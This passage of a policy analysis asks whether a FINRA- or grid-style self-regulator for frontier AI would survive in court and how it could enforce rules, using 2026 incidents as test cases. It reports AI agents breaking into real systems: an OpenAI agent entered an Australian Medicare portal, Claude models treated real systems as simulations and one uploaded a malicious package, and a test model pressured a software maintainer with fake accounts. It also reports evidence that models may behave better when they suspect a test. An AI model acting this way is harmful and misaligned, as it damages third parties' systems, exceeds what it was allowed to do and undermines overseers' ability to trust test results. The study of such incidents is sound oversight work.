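The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can write rules to control how the Authority investigates and can review every sanction afresh. The Eighth Circuit had agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July 2026.

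The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends the law by arguing that if the Authority penalizes a jockey for striking a horse too often, the FTC can watch the video of the race and decide for itself, so the Authority's decision works like a recommendation. This example is less reassuring for AI. An SRO's examiners might spend weeks in a developer's offices reading confidential training records, and an agency could not undo that inspection by later canceling the penalty.

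The government and the Authority both asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the Fifth Circuit case. The Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, so the law stayed in effect throughout the circuit except in Louisiana, where a separate ruling blocks it.

### Expelling a broker and suspending a model

FINRA has done better in court, except when it tried to expel a firm, Alpine, before the SEC could review the case. FINRA had ordered Alpine to stop certain practices, including charging unreasonable fees. It then concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

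The majority ruled narrowly and did not decide whether FINRA's officials needed government appointments, as the law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. FINRA changed its rules so that these expulsions wait for SEC review. In April 2026, trial judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. She found that FINRA is private and sufficiently subordinate to the SEC, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

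Suspending an AI model would probably raise the same problem as expelling a broker, because a successful appeal could come too late to save the model's sales. An SRO that could suspend a model before any agency review would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge, even in a court that accepts FINRA's authority.

But waiting for review could be dangerous if the model is already helping people attack hospitals. Congress could solve this by letting the SRO refer the emergency to an agency that can issue the order itself, much as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act.

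Under Hassabis's plan for compulsory tests before release, the SRO could keep a model off the market by taking too long to approve it, without making a decision that the developer could appeal. To prevent this, Congress could set a deadline after which the developer can take its case to the agency. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for agency review, and rules on whether a developer can release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

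The source of the rule may also matter. Quinn Emanuel points out that the D.C. Circuit twice noted that FINRA was enforcing its own rules against Alpine, not a federal law. An AI SRO might face less legal risk enforcing its own testing procedures than enforcing a statutory ban on dangerous models.

### Who appoints the officials, and who can remove them

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking ones.

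Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which often litigates against regulation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause because it enforces federal law without a single properly appointed officer. He concludes that Congress cannot copy it for AI. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026) similarly argues that directors who use power from Congress must be appointed like federal officers.

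Lower courts have mostly rejected this argument. They rely on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. By contrast, the horse-racing Authority's founders incorporated it under Delaware law before Congress acted, and the government appoints none of its directors. The Fifth Circuit therefore held that the Appointments Clause did not apply to the Authority, in the same decision that struck down its enforcement powers.

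That is a strong reply to Morgan for now, but the Supreme Court could change the test. D.C. Circuit Judge Justin Walker has already written that FINRA's hearing officers probably need proper appointments because they do much the same work as the SEC's judges.

Congress could avoid the dispute by having a department head appoint the SRO's directors, if the directors rank low enough to be appointed that way. It used a similar method for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an auditing regulator whose members the SEC appoints. But the SRO would then count as part of the government, and the president would have a stronger claim to control its directors.

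The president's control over the FTC has grown since *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot limit the president to removing FTC commissioners "for cause". The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court treated the Federal Reserve separately that day, holding that the administration had not given a Fed official a chance to argue her case.

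Thomas hopes a private board will protect AI safety rules from changes in political control. The nondelegation cases limit that protection. If a supervisor must be able to rewrite the SRO's rules and the president can remove the supervisor's leaders, the president can change the rules without removing anyone from the board.

### Fines and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people facing SEC fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial in federal court. The SEC had been trying such cases before its own judges without a jury, and FINRA's hearings have no jury either.

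Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage, raised this argument after FINRA barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay more than $130,000. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected his claim because he had not first raised it with the SEC. But according to Quinn Emanuel, the majority said he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury.

SROs can reply that their members gave up the right to a jury trial when they joined. Sixth Circuit Judge Eric Murphy questioned whether that argument still holds for brokers, because Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. An AI SRO would have the same difficulty. Alpine also claimed a right to a jury, but Howell ruled that the claim belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

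Whether a case against an AI developer requires a jury might depend on the violation. Lying to an examiner about a model's test results resembles fraud, for which juries have long awarded money, but failing to run a required biological-risk test has no obvious counterpart among traditional jury claims. A suspension is also less likely to require a jury than a fine, because it resembles an injunction, which a judge can normally order alone.

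### Competitors as judges

The Supreme Court's leading case on this problem is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the larger coal producers to set wages and hours for the others, and the Court held that this denied the others due process, or fair treatment under the law. It objected to regulation by private parties whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

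The horse-racing Authority survived a similar challenge, partly because the law bars its board members from having a financial interest in the horses it regulates. The challengers had also presented only the members' biographies and no evidence that anyone had acted out of self-interest.

Thomas would let a developer appeal an SRO decision to a board that includes governors with industry ties. A governor from one company might then vote on suspending a rival's model just before the governor's own company releases one. Excluding that governor would not be enough, because the industry has perhaps a dozen companies and nearly all of them compete with each other. A safer rule would let only independent governors hear cases and bar them and the examiners from owning shares in any developer.

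### How the power grid's system would fare

No court appears to have ruled on whether NERC's basic structure is constitutional. New York's lawsuit over the 100-kilovolt threshold and the federal power agency's lawsuit over fines both depended mainly on what Congress had authorized. Utilities helped design the system, and they settle nearly all their cases, so few have had much reason to challenge it. An AI developer facing the loss of a major product would have far more reason to do so.

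NERC differs from the other two bodies in ways that would both help and hurt it in court.

| | Horse-racing Authority | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency rewrite a rule? | Yes | Yes | No, but it can reject a rule or order a new one |
| Does the agency get a chance to review a sanction before it takes effect? | Not normally | Yes for fast-track expulsions, since the Alpine ruling | Yes for fines |
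| Can the agency enforce the rules itself? | No, according to the Fifth Circuit | Yes | Yes |

FERC's 30-day review gives NERC a good answer to the problem in *Alpine*. FERC can also enforce the standards itself, which is another advantage over the horse-racing system. But Regional Entities audit companies without asking FERC first, and under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, those audits are part of enforcement.

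NERC's rule-writing is harder to defend. The courts approved the horse-racing system only after the FTC gained the power to rewrite rules. FERC's power is more limited, but it can reject a standard for policy reasons, which the FTC originally could not do. That may be enough, but Congress would take an unnecessary risk by copying this part of the grid's system for AI.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

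A voluntary body avoids many of these constitutional problems because nobody has to join. But it has less protection from antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on AI self-regulation, calls antitrust the "central limiting doctrine" for private governance.

The antitrust limit would apply to much of what safety advocates want. A company can delay its own model as long as it likes, but if rivals agree to delay theirs, customers lose the benefit of competition among them.

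A good motive may not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that they had agreed on a specific safety test and left prices and release dates to each company. An industry-wide slowdown, which Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to coordinate, would be much harder to defend.

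Government supervision can protect a self-regulatory organization from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a nonmember without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim, noting that the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust challenge because the SEC had the power to supervise them and was using it. The White House accord of September 2026 encourages AI developers to agree on common standards, but encouragement alone does not exempt them from antitrust law.

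### What the president could do without Congress

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that mobilizes industry for national defense, offers a partial way around the antitrust problem. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims for actions within the agreement. Thomas would use this approach to set up an early SRO, which would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval.

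The government would have to connect the agreement to national defense, which is easier for tests of cyberattack or biological-weapon capabilities than for general reliability. It would also have to show that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Developers could still refuse to join, and the SRO could not fine those that refused.

*Governing AI Without Agencies* and Thomas propose tying government contracts to safety standards. This could put some pressure on developers, but a developer that sold mainly to consumers could ignore the standards, and the next president could drop the requirement.

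### What a statute would need

Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, a 2026 article by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. According to the abstract, Frazier sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government lacks expertise and moves too slowly. He considers the case incomplete, however, because its advocates may overlook the constitutional barriers and the past failures of self-regulation.

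The strong supervisor in Thomas's design addresses part of this concern, but letting only the board remove its own members could weaken the SRO's legal defense. The Fifth Circuit listed the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors for cause among the differences between FINRA and the horse-racing Authority.

A statute would have the best chance of surviving if it included these features:

- The supervisor can reject, rewrite or replace any rule for policy reasons.
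- The supervisor approves subpoenas and compulsory inspections, and can take over or stop an investigation.
- A suspension or fine takes effect only after the supervisor has had a chance to review it, within a short deadline. In an emergency, the supervisor issues the order itself.
- The supervisor seeks large fines in federal court, where the developer can have a jury.
- Only people without a financial interest in any developer decide cases.
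- The law either keeps the board clearly private or has its members properly appointed as federal officers.
- An antitrust exemption covers conduct under approved rules, but not side agreements on prices or release dates.

These features would leave the SRO with less independence than its supporters want. It could still draft each rule, run the tests and recommend penalties, the tasks where its engineers' knowledge would be most useful. Congress could also provide that if a court strikes down the SRO's enforcement powers, they pass to the supervisor. Otherwise, one developer's successful lawsuit could leave the industry with safety rules that nobody could enforce.

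## Applying the grid's enforcement process to AI developers

An AI SRO with sound legal powers would still have to show that a developer broke a rule, judge how serious the violation was and check that the developer had fixed the problem. Several incidents from 2026 provide test cases. In the best documented one, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government has released almost 100 pages of correspondence about the break-in.

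### The break-in at the Medicare portal

OpenAI had given the agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, the task of researching medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States).

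The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, deleted data, or kept its access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email.

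The incident involved other sites besides the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth site. OpenAI apologized for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

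### From a broken rule to a public notice

A grid enforcement case starts with a written requirement, and it is hard to find one that OpenAI broke. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law. California's narrow reporting rule probably didn't apply.

The simplest standard would ban models under test from contacting any outside system. An auditor could check that easily, but the ban would rule out tasks like this one, which presumably required the agent to look things up online. A more practical standard would require developers to send agents' web traffic through a filter that records each request and blocks known methods of attack. A named employee would have to approve any exception. The auditor could check all of this without working out what the agent was trying to do.

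The next requirement is prompt reporting. The email came 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI had recorded the incident after about 55 days, and the email followed 29 days later. Counting from August 12, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by August 15, and California's 15-day deadline would have required one by August 27. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, considers the late notice more worrying than the hack.

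But neither deadline would have shortened the first 55 days, and a deadline that starts on discovery gives a company a reason not to search thoroughly. The grid's penalties partly avoid this problem because they can cover every day a violation lasts, including days before the company noticed it. An AI standard could require developers to search their agents' logs within a week of each run. With billions of runs, they would need software to do most of the searching.

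An AI body would also need someone to receive reports. OpenAI chose to send the email to a public inbox, but it did not cause the days of delay there and between agencies. A reporting desk staffed around the clock could have passed the warning to Australia's cybersecurity agency the same day. An American SRO would need agreements with other countries to do this, since the victims of an American developer's agent could be anywhere.

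The SRO would then rate the risk. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, and the data the agent took has since become public. But an agent without normal safeguards ran instructions on a government server, and its developer didn't notice for weeks. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) notes that most Australians deal with the agency involved. A Regional Entity considers a violation's potential harm as well as its actual harm, so it would probably not treat a case like this as a compliance exception. An SRO that considered only the actual harm might have recorded the case as minor and not acted until a worse one occurred.

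Services Australia had to fix its server, and OpenAI had to keep its agents from repeating the attack elsewhere. OpenAI promised money for cyber defenses and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). These commitments may help Australia, but they don't show that OpenAI has fixed the cause. To check whether it has, an examiner could build a copy of the vulnerable portal and give the agent the same task many times. If a filter blocked the attack each time, that would be good evidence that the filter worked against that attack. If the agent didn't attack, the evidence would be weaker, because the agent might have recognized the copy as a test.

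Suppose the FRONTIER Act's proposed maximum penalty of $1 million a day had applied to late reporting. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have been 26 days late and owed up to $26 million. With a 15-day deadline, it would have been 14 days late and owed up to $14 million. If the SRO had set penalties the way NERC does, the actual amount would probably have been far lower.

The last step is public notice. Albanese announced the break-in on September 23, about two weeks after OpenAI's email. If the SRO had copied NERC's current policy, it might never have named OpenAI publicly, because NERC keeps cybersecurity violations confidential. Publicity led to a parliamentary hearing, an apology and a plan for a new regulator. Services Australia had a good reason for secrecy only until it fixed the server.

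Australia now plans to fill some of these gaps. Its regulator would be able to penalize developers that break security rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

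None of this is binding yet. The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that officials "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty to report. It sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

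Anthropic's disclosures look more like a utility's self-report. On July 30, 2026, the company announced three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it disclosed a fourth and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In all four cases, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*).

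A good self-report also explains the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so it did not blame the configuration mistake alone, though that would have been easier for a company that sells the models. It also notified everyone affected.

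But Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to find one of its incidents. The fourth incident dated from January, and the company didn't discover it until August. Anthropic had first relied on an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a run), but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. So the prospect of an outside review improved the company's own search before METR had read the missing transcripts.

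Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The search was much broader than any grid audit, but the first scan could miss a break-in that left none of the signs it looked for, and the review relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the conduct of others.

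Nobody had the authority to reject Anthropic's account or order a wider search. On the grid, a Regional Entity could have done both. Anthropic also received little obvious reward for coming forward. The headline on TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) shows the kind of publicity a candid developer can expect. To get more reports like this, an AI SRO would probably have to reduce penalties for self-reporting more than the grid does, and penalize concealment heavily enough that staying silent was not safer.

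### A few companies with billions of runs

NERC's register has more than 1,800 entries, while an AI SRO might have a dozen members. If the SRO hired the 300 engineers in Thomas's cost estimate, it would have 25 for each developer. It could then keep examiners at every developer all year, whereas the Regional Entities audit most of the companies they oversee only occasionally.

Developers are already trying this kind of access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, and raises questions about METR's independence. An evaluator that works so closely with a company may find more, but it may also become reluctant to risk its access. SRO examiners with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing theirs.

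Attackers already target outside evaluators, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' warning about spying on an SRO. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used for paid access to public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

The small number of companies makes enforcement harder in other ways. NERC has handled thousands of minor cases, so a utility and its Regional Entity know roughly what penalty to expect for a typical violation. An AI SRO might see only a few serious cases a year, so its early penalties would have little precedent, and the companies could afford to contest them.

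An AI SRO would also have more work than the number of developers suggests, because a developer may run its agents billions of times and contractors may build the tests. The same outside partner built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. If such a partner also worked for other developers, one mistake could spread across the industry. NERC registers companies by function, and an AI SRO could likewise register test builders as well as developers.

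### What a test can prove about a model

Grid auditors can compare a relay's settings with those in the owner's files, and the relay will not behave differently because an auditor is watching, but an AI model might. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, encountered this problem after its own incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it.

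The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answers about how it should behave are therefore poor evidence for an auditor trying to predict its actions.

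Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models are safer, or that they behave better when they suspect a test. An auditor who had only the attack rate could not tell which, so a developer could honestly report a low rate and still release a model that behaves badly in ordinary use.

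In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a simulation. Both problems make it hard to infer from a test how a model will behave outside testing. They also mean a developer can't make a test safe just by telling the model that nothing in it is real.

AI auditors have one advantage over grid auditors, because they can often read a full record of what a model did and rerun the situation with one detail changed. After a blackout, investigators have to reconstruct events from many companies' records, and they can't cause a second blackout to check their explanation. AI systems are therefore fairly well suited to investigation after an incident, even though tests are weak evidence that another incident won't happen.

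### Rare failures

The grid's protection systems fail often enough to produce useful statistics, with a misoperation rate of 5.6 percent in 2024. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's first search found three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500.

Suppose an auditor tested a model whose true rate of break-ins was one in 23,500 runs, and that the runs were independent. In 1,000 runs, the auditor would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one break-in. The auditor would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance. If the same model were deployed and did a million similar runs a day, it would produce about 43 break-ins daily.

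The real rate for Anthropic's models is unknown. Most of the 141,006 runs may not have had internet access, so the rate among those that did was probably higher. But the example shows why a clean result from a small test is weak evidence against failures that are rare in each run but still common across a large business.

Penalties imposed after a violation may also come too late to prevent serious harm. A utility penalized for a small relay failure can fix the relay before it contributes to a blackout. The 2026 break-ins can serve as a similar warning for AI developers, because they exposed faulty controls but did limited damage. There might be no such warning before a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so an SRO that could act only after a violation would be badly suited to that danger.

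### Whether developers share one another's risk

AI developers have less direct reason than electric utilities to police one another. One utility's mistake can cut off power to a neighboring utility's customers, but when OpenAI's agent harmed a government agency, the products of OpenAI's competitors kept working. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to release a model before a rival does.

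AI developers do share a political risk. The new Australian standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Anthropic would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI, even though it told a parliamentary hearing that it had found no unauthorized contact between its models and Australian government systems. The nuclear industry's peer reviews grew out of a similar fear that an accident at one company would harm every company.

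The same hearing shows the limit of this comparison, since Anthropic could present its clean result within minutes or hours of OpenAI's apology. A nuclear utility gains little from a distant competitor's accident, because its customers usually can't switch and the public may turn against every reactor. An AI developer, however, may win the customers its rival loses. It could therefore sincerely want stricter rules and also want them to hurt its rival more than itself.

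### Software that crosses borders

A transmission line stays in one place, so regulators always know which law applies to it. The Medicare case, by contrast, involved an American company's model and an Australian server. Australia's main power over OpenAI is its control of access to the Australian market. Restricting that access should work on a company that wants Australian customers, but it would do little to a developer that has none and whose agent breaks into an Australian website.

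The grid's enforcement process is even harder to apply to open-weight models. A utility can repair a relay when a regulator orders it to, but a developer can't recall every copy of a model. Thomas's plan to regulate the cloud companies that offer these models wouldn't cover some copies, so an SRO would have to do most of its work on these models before their release.

The difference is smaller during training. Frontier developers need large data centers, which are physical, expensive and hard to hide, and the companies that run them can keep records. The Medicare agent was also a model that OpenAI had not released, so a regulator with authority over OpenAI's internal testing could have dealt with it through OpenAI.

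### Slow rules for fast-changing models

NERC took 12 years to turn a known cold-weather danger into an enforceable rule. AI models change much faster. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of July, the company had disclosed break-ins by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A standard that named a particular test could be out of date before its first audit.

This is less of a barrier than it seems. The grid's process can move quickly, and NERC wrote draft standards for data centers within four months of FERC's order. Many duties also would not change with the models. For example, a developer should report a break-in within three days regardless of which model it has. An SRO could put lasting duties in its standards and list the current tests in a technical supplement, which its staff would update every few months with quick approval from the supervisor.

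Direct government regulation is also slow. Australia had its incident in June 2026 and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the detailed rules will probably take longer.

### What a fine would cost a developer

Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) at $100 billion by July 2026. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, or about 0.4 percent of that revenue.

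The table uses a hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, half the combined total. In this example, a new model brings in a fifth of the developer's revenue, or about $27.4 million a day.

| Sanction | Cost | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| NERC's best-known penalty, from 2019 | $10 million | 0.02% |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 0.7% |
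| Suspension of the new model for 30 days | $822 million | 1.6% |
| Fine of 3 percent of revenue, as in the EU | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| Suspension of the new model for 90 days | $2.47 billion | 4.9% |

The suspension figures are upper estimates because some customers would use the company's older model, others would wait, and the company would save the cost of running the new one. But even if the true loss were a quarter of the revenue, a 30-day suspension would cost about $205 million, compared with $30 million for a daily fine of $1 million over the same period.

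Suppose the developer could release the model 30 days early by skipping a required test, for a true gain of $205 million. If it had a 50 percent chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $411 million to make the early release unprofitable. The maximum EU-style fine would exceed that amount, but the $30 million in daily fines would be far too small, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

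A suspension also has to be expensive to ignore. The FRONTIER Act would charge $10 million a day for defying an order, but this developer's new model brings in $27.4 million a day. Unless the costs of running the model used up most of that revenue, the company could profit by defying the order and paying the penalty. The bill's criminal penalties for willful defiance are important because executives could face prison even if defiance were profitable.

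Suspension is a more realistic threat for AI than for the grid, because customers of a suspended model can usually switch to an older model or a competitor. Switching may become harder as hospitals and other services come to depend on particular models. Suspending a release also would not have stopped the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was using internally. A sanction suited to that case would bar internal agents from using the internet until an examiner had verified the repair.

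### Standards an SRO could enforce now

The reliability of the evidence varies widely between possible AI standards. An SRO could enforce some with methods auditors already use, but others would need measurements that don't exist yet.

| Standard | What an examiner would check | Enforceable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | When staff found the incident and when they reported it | Yes |
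| Protect model weights | Access records, and the result of a simulated theft | Yes |
| Control test environments' connections to the internet | Network settings, and attempts to get out | Yes |
| Search agents' logs promptly | Dates of searches, and whether they catch planted examples | Yes, with an agreed limit on misses |
| Follow the company's own safety framework | Test dates, results and release decisions, compared with the framework | Yes, where the framework is specific |
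| Run set tests for dangerous capabilities | The company's records, and the examiner's own repeat of the tests | Partly |
| Prove that a model is safe | No agreed measure | No |

The planted examples would address the weakness in Anthropic's first search. An examiner could hide 100 invented break-ins among a company's transcripts and count how many its software found. If the software found 90, the company would have a rough estimate of how often it misses break-ins of that kind. The SRO could require a better result the next year.

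Tests for dangerous capabilities are only partly enforceable because a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that gives working help with a cyberattack has shown that it can, but if it fails to help, the examiner may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back. An SRO could therefore reasonably require extra safeguards after a high score, but it should not treat a low score as proof that the model is safe.

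Developers could start on the enforceable standards without waiting for Congress by signing contracts that impose fines for late reports or poor security, as western utilities did in 1999 with four measurable criteria. A developer could still refuse to sign, or could sign and later leave.

An SRO that starts with what it can measure could spend its time fining companies for late paperwork while a dangerous model passes every check. It could reduce this risk by also making developers run the less reliable safety tests and publish the results without a pass mark, much as NERC calculated simulated fines before it had the power to collect real ones. Researchers could then compare the results with later incidents to learn which tests gave any warning. Until some tests had been shown to give warning, the supervisor would have to use judgment in deciding whether to hold back a model that looked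 dangerous, and would need the power to hold it back without proof that the developer had broken a standard.
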